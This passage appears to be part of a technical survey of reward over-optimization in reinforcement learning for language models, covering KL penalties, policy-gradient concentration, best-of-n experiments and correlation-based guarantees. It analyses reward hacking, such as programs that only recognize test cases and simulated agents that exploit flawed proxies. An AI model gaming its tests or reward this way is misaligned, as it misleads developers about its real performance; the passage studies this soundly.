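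Without the penalty, the objective does not distinguish between policies with the same expected score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this for a verifier that marks each answer 1 or 0, as in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the score. Every distribution over passing answers has an expected score of 1, whether it repeats a single answer or keeps all the variety of the base model. If some passing programs solve the problem and others merely recognize the test cases, every split between them has the same expected score. In principle, a very small penalty breaks the tie, because as its weight β goes to 0, the exact optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to passing answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

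Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model, and then the small penalty stops helping. Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first token equals the last. About 35% of the base policy's sequences pass. The trained policy is a bigram model, which picks the third token based only on the second, without access to the first. Its easiest way to pass reliably is to repeat one token. Gradient ascent on the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.2 puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and with β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model puts about 49% on the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

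Suppose an expert valued only those six. The average value under the base would be about 0.17. Reweighting by score could raise it to 0.49, the average value of a passing sequence. The trained policy at β = 0.1 almost always passes, but its average value is only 0.02 to 0.03. A different expert who valued 000 would rate the same policy highly, though its score and KL penalty would be the same in both cases.

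For agents that act over many steps, the environment imposes a limit of its own. Reweighting whole episodes by their final score would make lucky episodes more common, including ones where a coin outside the agent's control came up heads. No policy can do that, which is why Kwa and colleagues' theorem about language models assumes that the model's own choices are the only source of randomness. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at small multi-step environments such as grid worlds and random transition tables. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, on which expected reward is a linear function, so strong optimization drives the policy into a corner. A proxy that differs enough from the true reward sends it to a different corner. In 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments,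 true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. (That figure depends on how they drew the pairs of rewards, so it isn't a forecast for any particular system.)

### What policy gradient does to ties

Training also departs from reweighting by score when the model could represent the right answer perfectly well. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust the parameters in the direction that raises expected score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version with one prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy, which turns a number for each output (its *logit*) into a probability. In the simplest case each output has its own parameter, and its logit changes at the rate

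(probability of the output) × (its score − the current average score).

When two outputs have the same above-average score, the more common one gains probability faster, so the gap between them widens.

Suppose program A has base probability 20%, program B has 10%, and a single failing output has the other 70%. Both programs pass the tests, but A only recognizes the test cases while B is a real solution, so V is 1 for B and 0 otherwise. We can solve the equations exactly because 1/exp(logit of B) − 1/exp(logit of A) stays constant during training.

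| Share of outputs that pass | Ratio of A to B under policy gradient | Average V under policy gradient | Average V under reweighting by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (base) | 2 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 99.9% | 43 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Average value rises, peaks and then falls below its base level, the familiar pattern of over-optimization. The fall comes entirely from the changing ratio of A to B, since no passing output is worse than it was at the start. Reweighting by score would have kept that ratio at 2 to 1.

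The equations above contain no sampling noise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes concentration to the expected-score objective itself, with a KL penalty only counteracting it. Real runs add sampling noise, because a developer samples a limited number of answers per prompt. Whichever passing answer is sampled first gets reinforced, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced again. An answer that is never sampled gets no credit of its own.

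An answer can gain or lose probability through its resemblance to other answers, because all outputs share the model's parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this effect with the gradient of each answer's log-probability. To a first approximation, an update from one answer changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate, times the first answer's advantage, times the inner product of the two gradients. They took correct answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to competition mathematics problems and sorted them by method of solution. Answers that used the same method had much more positive inner products than answers that used different methods, whose inner products were small or negative. All these answers had the same score, since all were correct. Reinforcing one of them raises the probability of answers that use the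 same method and may lower the probability of other correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also prove, under conditions on learning rate and answer length, that three popular RLVR algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability for a prompt on one group of mutually reinforcing answers. Their experiments end in an abrupt loss of accuracy, even in runs with a divergence penalty. This loss is a poor example of Goodhart's law because the score collapses too. The coupling measurements are better evidence for this section's point.

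In an experiment closer to the example of the two programs, Shang and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts with two formatting constraints. They gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, so an answer could score 0.5 by satisfying either one. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, but it could learn both if only fully correct answers were rewarded. When the constraints were similarly difficult at the start, either scheme tended to work. In some cases where the constraints were very unequal in difficulty, however, partial credit taught the model both and all-or-nothing credit failed.

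### When value and error start out independent

In the two-program example, V and X were dependent at the base because no program had both. Policy gradient can lower average value even without this dependence. Shang and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where a mediocre output is much more common than the best one. If the best output is rare enough at the start, exact policy gradient first lowers its probability and gets stuck near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. When value and error are independent, a common overrated output can have the same effect as the mediocre one.

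Suppose the true value V is 1 for one base output in a thousand, the error X is 1 for half of all base outputs, and the two are independent. Every output that scores 2 has V = 1, but such outputs are very rare, and nearly every output that scores 1 has X = 1 and V = 0. The table compares three ways of raising the average score from about 0.5. Each entry is the number of outputs per thousand with V = 1.

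| Average score | Exponential tilting | Policy gradient, one parameter for V and one for X | Policy gradient, one parameter per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 26 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 30 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

In the last column, the logits of the valuable outputs barely move because each update is multiplied by the output's tiny probability. The logit of the common overrated output climbs quickly and takes probability from everything else. By the time the average score reaches 0.99, four fifths of the value is gone. A policy with the same distribution of scores but the base mixture at each score would have had 1.1 valuable outputs per thousand, so the fall below the base comes from changes within score levels. D is less than a thousandth of a nat, because removing most of the good outputs adds very little to it when they are rare.

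Exact training would eventually find the outputs that score 2 and end with V = 1 every time, but a developer who sees an average score of 0.999 rising slowly is unlikely to wait that long.

The middle column uses the same base, score and exact gradients, but different parameters. One parameter raises or lowers the probability of every output with V = 1, and the other does the same for X = 1. Such a policy always keeps value and error independent, and policy gradient changes the first parameter at a rate equal to the variance of V, so average value cannot fall. It rises much less than under tilting because error varies more at the base, so early training changes error more than value. Shang and colleagues find something similar when outputs share features. A mediocre output need not delay training if its features point the same way as the best output's, but one with opposed features delays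 it further and may block it permanently.

Neglecting rare outputs can also help. The previous section's one-in-a-million outputs, which are terrible but score 10, ruin the results of both a high cutoff and strong tilting, but they will probably never affect policy gradient. Shang and colleagues prove that if the scorer is wrong only about outputs with a small enough total probability at the start, training on its scores stays close to training on true value. However, the permitted probability shrinks quickly with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 for each additional unit when feature vectors have length one.

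They therefore classify a scorer's errors as harmful, benign or beneficial for a given policy and training method. Beneficial errors include underrating a mediocre output that would otherwise have trapped the policy. This makes it harder to choose a reward model by its accuracy. After training four language models against 13 reward models each, Shang and colleagues found that ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gain in simulated true reward, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

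### Does training resemble conditioning on a high score?

Most of the theorems about independence treat optimization as either a cutoff or a tilt, and critics have asked whether reinforcement learning is enough like either. For example, a commenter on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, suspected that a network contains somewhat separate machinery for being right and for being highly rated. If so, training could strengthen the machinery for being highly rated without strengthening the machinery for being right, and so break the correlation between them that filtering would have preserved.

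Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, turned this into a small model. A network mixes the outputs of three modules, using weights that add up to 1. The first module contributes to both truth and persuasiveness, the second only to truth, and the third only to persuasiveness. Each module's output is normal with variance 1, the means are 1, 1 and 2 in that order, and the weights start out equal. Average persuasiveness is then 1 and average truth is 0.67. Samples with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of 1.17. If training can adjust only the weights, it puts all the weight on the third module, which also gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but an average truth of 0.

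Paul Christiano replied that this network *cannot* produce the distribution that filtering produces, and that with a KL penalty such a limitation is the only way to get the mismatch. This is true of the exact optimum over policies the network can represent, but a run that stops early or settles in a local optimum can also produce a mismatch. Marks accepted that the model depended on the network's limited expressiveness, and doubted that it explained the over-optimization people had observed, since best-of-n shows over-optimization too. Dymetman's bigram model has the same limitation, and it lets one see exactly which sequences the policy stops producing.

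The argument resumed in 2023 in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the informal companion to the post with the early theorems. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimization as conditioning on a high score, but concedes that this is a simplification because stochastic gradient descent has too many biases to list. Even so, it says one way to justify an alignment plan is to explain why training on feedback would differ importantly from conditioning on high feedback. A critic objected to privileging the comparison with conditioning, and asked why, if gradient descent has so many biases, the burden should fall on the person who thinks they matter.

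Kwa answered that someone would have to engineer those biases to favour V over X, because training uses only the sum of V and X. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gains and over-optimization came at the same relative rate in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n, which made "training does about as well as conditioning" a sensible null hypothesis.

The first half of this answer is only partly convincing. The score doesn't direct the biases of gradient descent towards V, but those biases don't necessarily cancel out. In the example of the two programs, they favour whichever passing program was more common at the base. The result was very bad when the common program, A, was the fake and B was the real solution. If the common program is the real one instead, then at a pass rate of 99% average value is 0.92 under policy gradient and 0.66 under reweighting by score. A developer can therefore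 ask a more specific question than whether training resembles conditioning, namely whether the honest or the overrated outputs are easier to find among base outputs that score well. The honest ones may well be easier for a strong model on an easy task, but on a task the model can barely do, it will probably find the shortcut first.

Kwa's position is still reasonable as a null hypothesis to test for each training method. It is much weaker as a premise in a safety argument, because the coin policy lowered value with less than one nat.

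### When the scorer changes too

All of this assumes that the evaluator stays fixed. Wahi distinguishes three processes: selecting high-scoring outputs from a fixed generator, repeatedly adapting a policy to a fixed evaluator, and *co-adaptation*, where developers also revise the evaluator in response to what the policy does. In co-adaptation, which Wahi takes from work by Wang and colleagues on reward hacking, the policy exploits the current evaluator, developers repair it, and the policy adapts to the repaired version in the next round of training.

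Co-adaptation can change the relationship between score and value even if each round only reweights outputs by score. Suppose the first judge's score is V + X₁ and the second's is V + X₂. After both rounds, an output's weight depends on both scores, so outputs with equal scores from the second judge no longer have their original proportions.

The coins show how a round of selection can lower average value. The first judge keeps outputs with V + X ≥ 1, which raises average value to 2/3. A clumsy revision of the judge then counts the same error twice, and the developer keeps outputs with V + 2X ≥ 2. Only the two outputs with X = 1 remain, and average value drops back to 1/2. Value and error were independent at the original base, but the first cutoff made them negatively dependent before the second round began.

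Average value cannot end up below its level under the *original* base in this way, as long as V was independent there of all the judges' errors taken together and every round gives higher scores at least as much weight as lower ones. Among outputs with the same combination of errors, a better output then has at least as large a total weight as a worse one. But this requires the errors to be fixed properties of the outputs. If developers retrain a judge on the policy's latest answers, its errors on all outputs depend on what the policy has learned to produce, and an independence assumption made before the first round does little to constrain them.

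## What experiments show about base and optimized policies

Comparing best-of-n with training helps separate the three sources of dependence because the two methods can change different things. For a given prompt, best-of-n only reweights base outputs by score. If average true value falls as n grows, then m(u), the average true value of base outputs at score u, must fall somewhere as u rises, so the cause lies in the base distribution. If average value drops below its level at n = 1, then value and error must be dependent in the base distribution for at least some prompts, because best-of-n cannot cause such a drop when they are independent. Training can also change the mix of outputs at each score, and it must have done so if a trained policy has the same score distribution as a best-of-n policy but a different average value.

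Independence is hard to test directly because reward-model scores have no natural unit. If U = V + X with X independent of V, doubling every score changes the error to V + 2X, which depends on V. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so doubling the scores doesn't change which outputs it selects. If true value under best-of-n falls below the base policy's, that therefore rules out independence on every scale, including scales that stretch high scores more than low ones.

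Wahi lists four ways true reward can change as selection increases, taken from Khalaf and colleagues: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. For best-of-n, the rise-then-fall pattern needs to be split into two cases.

| Average true value as n grows | Could value and error be independent at the base? |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Yes, but many dependent errors give the same curve |
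| Rises, then falls, but stays above the base | Yes, if the errors are heavy-tailed or form separate clusters |
| Rises, then falls below the base | No |
| Falls from the start | No |
| Falls, then rises | No |

### The 2022 scaling experiments

Measuring these curves with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score is the *gold reward*. They had this model pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

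In both cases gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured from its base average, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

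Gao and colleagues report a fall in gold reward from a peak, which is weaker evidence than a fall below the base level. Their formula gives a rough estimate of how close the experiments came to that level. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Since n = 60,000 corresponds to about 10 nats, the fitted curve crosses the base level within the tested range only if it peaks before 2.5 nats, or an n of about 32. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies an unlimited loss eventually. If best-of-n followed the formula that far, no proxy with a positive β could have errors independent of gold reward, but this extrapolates well past the data.

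The best-of-n results show that m(u) falls over some range of scores for at least some prompts. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, but errors that are independent of true value could also make m(u) fall if they have heavy tails or form separate clusters.

The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the earlier example with one terrible output in a million. That suggests the errors were spread over many kinds of answer, although averaging over prompts would also smooth out sudden changes. The curve for a single prompt can jump around. Gao and colleagues give the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

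| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer with the highest proxy score changes from right to wrong somewhere between n = 10 and n = 30. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so gold reward is only a proxy for true value. If both models make the same mistake, the experiment counts it as value. Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic setting may not carry over to real labels, because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

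Policy size made little difference to over-optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better level and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was almost the same. The two policies have different base distributions, so over-optimization is probably not specific to one base distribution.

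### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal scores

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score than when they plotted it against KL divergence. Early on, reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did.

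One might expect both differences from policy gradient. Early updates favour answers that are already common, which may be overrated. Later, policy gradient misses very rare answers with huge errors, whereas best-of-n finds them once n is large enough. If this explanation is right, training first worsened and then improved the mixture of answers at each score.

But the plot compares *average* scores, and two policies with the same average score can have different average values even if neither has changed that mixture. Suppose m(u) = u − u²/4, which peaks at 2 and has roughly the shape that the best-of-n results suggest. A policy whose answers all score 1.6 has an average value of 0.96. If half of the answers score 0.6 and half score 2.6, the average score is still 1.6, but the average value is 0.71. Reinforcement learning could therefore have reached its higher peak just by producing a narrower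 range of scores.

Pooling prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose answers to prompt A score 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their value equals their score. Answers to prompt B score 1 or 2 with equal probability and are all worthless. Among base answers that score 1, the average value is 1/2. Best-of-n with a large n always picks an answer that scores 1 for prompt A and 2 for prompt B, so the average value of answers scoring 1 rises to 1, even though the relation between score and value within each prompt is unchanged. A trained policy may also improve its score much more on some prompts than on others, in a pattern quite unlike best-of-n's.

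The same paper compares reinforcement learning runs with and without a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise gold reward. Before gold reward peaks, a penalized run must therefore have less gold reward than an unpenalized run with the same proxy score. The two runs share a base policy and a scorer, so they must differ in the spread of their scores, in how they divide the gains among prompts, or in the mixture of answers at each score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

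A cleaner experiment would draw a large pool of base answers for each prompt, reweight them to match the trained policy's distribution of proxy scores, and compare the two averages of gold reward. Any difference beyond sampling error would mean that training had changed the average gold reward of answers with the same proxy score. This works only for scores that base answers reach, and heavy training can produce much higher ones.

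### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tried to rule out heavy tails by measuring reward models directly. They tested two open models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an upper tail somewhat heavier than a normal one and one outlier. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. They also used the Hill estimator, which estimates how slowly a tail falls from the ratios of the largest values to one another. It should settle at a steady value if the tail is heavy, and on Llama's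 texts it did not. (The estimate changes if one adds a constant to every score, which is awkward for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.)

These are tails of the score U, not of the error X. If X had a heavy upper tail and were independent of V, U would have one too, because an ordinary value would not cancel an enormous error. Light-tailed scores therefore imply that either the error has a light upper tail or error and value are dependent. If errors were light-tailed and independent of value, gold reward should have kept rising in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. It did not, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and value are probably dependent. They suggest that answers with high error may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard.

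Two other explanations are possible. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models. Or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't.

The first possibility is hard to rule out, because a failure with a base probability of one in a million has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16,000 texts. The second looks less likely, because Gao and colleagues also recorded how fast their *proxy* scores grew. Under both methods, the scores ended up growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and the best-of-n curve bent slightly downwards. The maximum of many normal draws behaves the same way. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the expected maximum grows by a factor of about 1.3 for a normal variable but about 3.9 for one whose tail falls as 1/x³. The proxies that showed over-optimization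 therefore seem to have had light upper tails out to about one answer in 60,000.

This makes dependence at the base the most likely explanation, though the argument still has gaps. Light-tailed independent errors can cause a temporary decline if they come in clusters. If true value has an upper limit, gold reward could level off without any dependence, but Gao and colleagues saw it decline.

### Two ways of reweighting the same answers

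Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic design in 2026 with larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 answers from the same Qwen model for each of 128 new prompts and scored them with both the gold model and the proxy.

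They applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to this one pool. For best-of-n they used an estimator that averages over all subsets of the pool. If an answer ranks i-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it wins in a random subset of size n is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each method therefore puts a different set of weights on the same million or so answers. Since both sets of weights depend only on the scores, the difference between the methods at equal average scores measures how much the *shape* of the score distribution matters, which is what one would need to know to interpret the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

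The two curves also start and end at the same points. Every answer has equal weight at n = 1 or with a very large β, and all the weight falls on the top-scoring answer at n = 8,192 or as β approaches 0. Both methods therefore end with the same gold reward, and whether it is below the base depends on just 128 selected answers. If the gold reward of these answers varies about as much as that of ordinary ones, the standard error of their average is about 0.09 standard deviations.

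The published analysis by Aouad and colleagues focuses on the highest gold reward along each proxy's curve and how it grows with the number of comparisons M. The formula a + b · √(log M) fits this growth closely under both methods. With the smallest proxy, R² is 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting. With random preference noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² is 0.951 and 0.947. These fits do not establish that gold reward declines after its maximum under either method, because they would look the same if it levelled off.

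The theory of Aouad and colleagues has no decline either. To show that their upper limit on true reward can nearly be reached, they construct a proxy whose score is the expected true reward given the preference data. An answer that scores 3 is worth 3 on average, so m(u) = u. Any policy that chooses answers using only the prompt and the preference data has an average value equal to its average score, however hard it optimizes.

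The errors of this ideal proxy depend on value, with Cov(V, X) = −Var(X). A scorer with independent errors can't be calibrated, because its high scores overstate value on average. Because calibration requires this dependence, finding it under the base policy is not in itself a bad sign.

Aouad and colleagues also plotted gold rewards for four prompts. All four distributions were left-skewed (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22), which suggests that very good answers are rarer than they would be under a normal distribution. When true value has a short upper tail, gold reward can level off early even if the proxy's errors are independent of true value.

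This experiment's data would allow a much more direct test. Each of the million answers has both a proxy score and a gold reward, so one could estimate m(u) for every prompt and check whether it falls at high proxy scores.

### Proxies in simulated environments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare base and optimized policies in five environments. They require a proxy to be positively correlated with true reward under the base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy brings true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation was positive under the base policy in all five environments, and it broke down after reinforcement learning without a penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. (The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.)

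| Environment | The proxy's fault | Base policy | Optimized on the proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.4 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599 | −43.4 |
| Language model | Is a much smaller reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 | not tried |
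| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The experiments correlate true reward with the proxy, not with the proxy's error. A positive correlation therefore doesn't show that the error is independent of true reward, because many dependent errors would also produce one. A weaker correlation after optimization doesn't prove harm, since range restriction alone can cause it. The fall in average true reward is much stronger evidence that something went wrong.

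If best-of-n had caused these falls, they would refute independence at the base. But they came from reinforcement learning, which can bring value below the base in other ways, so we need to look at how the proxies fail. In the traffic simulator, the optimized policy stops a car on the on-ramp for good. Average speed rises because highway traffic flows freely, but the commutes of the drivers stuck behind the car grow without limit, so the same action creates the error and destroys the value. The tomato robot has a similar problem, since it can't water plants while it stands in the sprinkler. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a sample of ordinary driving would contain almost no sign of this dependence.

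The language-model environment is closer to the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for true value, and the policy has 1.4 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger model's reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

They also trained in this environment five times with a KL penalty and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting answers with the base policy's. At the best penalty weight they found, the trained policies won between 12% and 54% of the comparisons, depending on the random seed. The tilted distribution depends only on the base policy, the scorer and β, so if all five runs had reached it, their win rates would have been nearly the same. At least one run ended far from it, so the tilted distribution is a poor predictor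 of a single training run's result.

### Reward models on the policy's own answers

Researchers can also look for dependence by measuring how a reward model's accuracy changes as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates this with a toy task in which the policy chooses points in a plane. A reward model trained on the base policy's choices ranks those choices well but is inaccurate on the trained policy's choices, and training stalls early.

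They attribute this to a reward model that cannot represent true reward exactly. Such a model must trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and training makes it most accurate on the answers that are common in its data. Once the policy prefers other answers, a different trade-off would be better. Even unlimited comparisons from the base policy do not remove the problem.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the *same* comparisons with new weights. Each pair gets the weight

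[π(a) · π(b)] / [π₀(a) · π₀(b)],

where a and b are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ is the base policy. If both answers have become 10 times as probable, the pair counts 100 times as much. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this led to significantly better policies than standard training, without any new labels.

The correction can only use answers that the base policy produced and people labelled. Since it helps, some of the reward model's harmful errors must have been detectable in the base sample, where ordinary training gave them too little weight. The correction can't help with answers too rare to appear in that sample. The bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also gets looser in proportion to the largest weight, so the method becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the base policy.

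Fresh labels would cover more. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of training a new reward model on the current policy's answers in each of k rounds. If each round covers a distance d/k and follows the same fitted curve, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d) + β · d · log k.

The extra term is the gain from retraining. It offsets part of the loss attributed to extremal Goodhart but doesn't reduce the regressional part, which is inferred from α. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up, and it must fail when the number of rounds, k, is large.

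Most published accuracy figures are measured on a fixed set of answers, so they are weak evidence about optimized policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports two accuracy figures for each reward model, one on answers from the initial policy and one on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper calls the first figure on-policy, but it still describes the base distribution. The experiments also include a scorer that ranks every pair correctly but gives answers very similar scores. Plain policy gradient would learn slowly from it because each update is proportional to the differences between scores.

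The prompts used to measure a reward model's accuracy also matter. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted which reward model would lead to the best policy much better than accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 did. Accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the gain in simulated true reward.

*Reward Bias Substitution* considers what happens when developers repair a single bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. The repair may succeed, go too far, or push the policy towards another bias, such as flattery. The paper proves that all three outcomes can look identical in any score computed on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy and win rate, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer. This is because the policy's answers after training come from a different distribution.

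A developer can measure proxy error under best-of-n by auditing base policy answers at the scores that best-of-n will reach, but measuring it for a trained policy requires someone to label the answers that policy produces.

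## Guarantees that do not assume independence

Nobody can check that error is independent of value among outputs too rare to sample. But a thousand labels are usually enough to estimate some weaker properties of the base distribution, such as the correlation between score and true value. These properties limit how badly an optimized policy can do, provided the developer limits how far the policy moves from the base.

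### Correlation at the base

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a positive correlation r between score and true reward under the base policy. This rules out scores like −V, which lowers V when optimized but was never a plausible proxy for it. The threshold for hacking is the base policy's true reward, which is sensible because a developer who ends up below it would have done better not to optimize.

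Earlier definitions placed stricter requirements on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues, for example, found that a proxy is "unhackable" in their sense only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. A proxy that is merely correlated with the true reward can be wrong by any amount on outputs the base policy hardly ever produces.

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem turns the correlation into a lower bound on true value. Let Z_V and Z_U be value and score in standard units, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution. Split the score into a part that follows value and a remainder:

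Z_U = r · Z_V + W.

Under the base distribution, W has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², and it may depend on V in any way that leaves the two uncorrelated. After optimization its average is E₀[w · W], where w is each output's new probability divided by its old one. This equals E₀[(w − 1) · W], because W averages zero at the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

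E[W] ≤ √( (1 − r²) · χ² ), where χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²].

The quantity χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new distribution from the base. Keeping the top fraction q of outputs, for example, gives χ² = 1/q − 1. Substituting the bound on W into the first equation gives the theorem:

E[Z_V] ≥ (1/r) · ( E[Z_U] − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

True value must therefore rise whenever the average score rises by more than √((1 − r²) · χ²) standard deviations. The theorem requires finite variances and a policy that produces only outputs the base could also produce.

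The proof holds regardless of why the probabilities changed, so it also covers training that changes the mix of outputs at a given score. In the two-coin example, r is 0.71. The cutoff and the trained policy gave the same distribution of scores, but χ² is 1/3 for the cutoff and 11/9 for the trained policy. For the cutoff, the theorem guarantees that average value rises by at least 0.04, and the actual rise was 0.17. For the trained policy, the theorem guarantees only that average value falls by no more than 0.22, and the actual fall was 0.17.

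### How much the guarantee gives up

The guarantee is weak even when optimization works well. Suppose V and X are independent standard normals, so r is again 0.71, and the developer knows only r, the scores and χ².

| Optimizer | χ² | Actual gain in average V | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting, β = 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Tilting, β = 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | −0.53 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
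| Best-of-16 | 7.3 | 1.25 | −0.20 |

For tilting, the guaranteed gain is largest near β = 2 and falls to zero by about 0.63 nats of KL divergence. For best-of-n, the χ² divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the guaranteed gain is positive only up to n = 12. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would extend that limit to between 50 and 60.

The bound has to be this pessimistic because very different scorers can have the same correlation. Adding the one-in-a-million outputs from the earlier example, which are terrible but score 10, only changes r from 0.7071 to 0.7070, so any guarantee based on r alone must allow for such outputs.

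Estimating r takes few labels compared with testing independence. A thousand labels are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.71 to within about 0.03, unless very rare outputs contribute much of the variance. If the one-in-a-million outputs had a value of −10,000 instead of −10, the variance of V would be about 101 instead of 1, and a sample of a thousand would almost certainly include none of those outputs.

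Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the bound isn't positive for any policy, even though some policy improves both score and true reward. In one of them, much of the variation in scores comes from differences between starting situations, which the agent can't choose. A language model can't choose its prompts either, so it makes sense to estimate r among answers to the same prompt.

### Agents that act over many steps

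For an agent, the theorem applies to the policy's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters over time. It gives each pair of state s and action a the weight

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Average reward under μ is then the policy's discounted return, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The proof goes through as before with state-action pairs in place of outputs.

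Developers more often penalize changes in the *action distribution*, the policy's choices in each state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot giving a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent, because small changes in its actions can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action distributions can give a lower bound like theirs.

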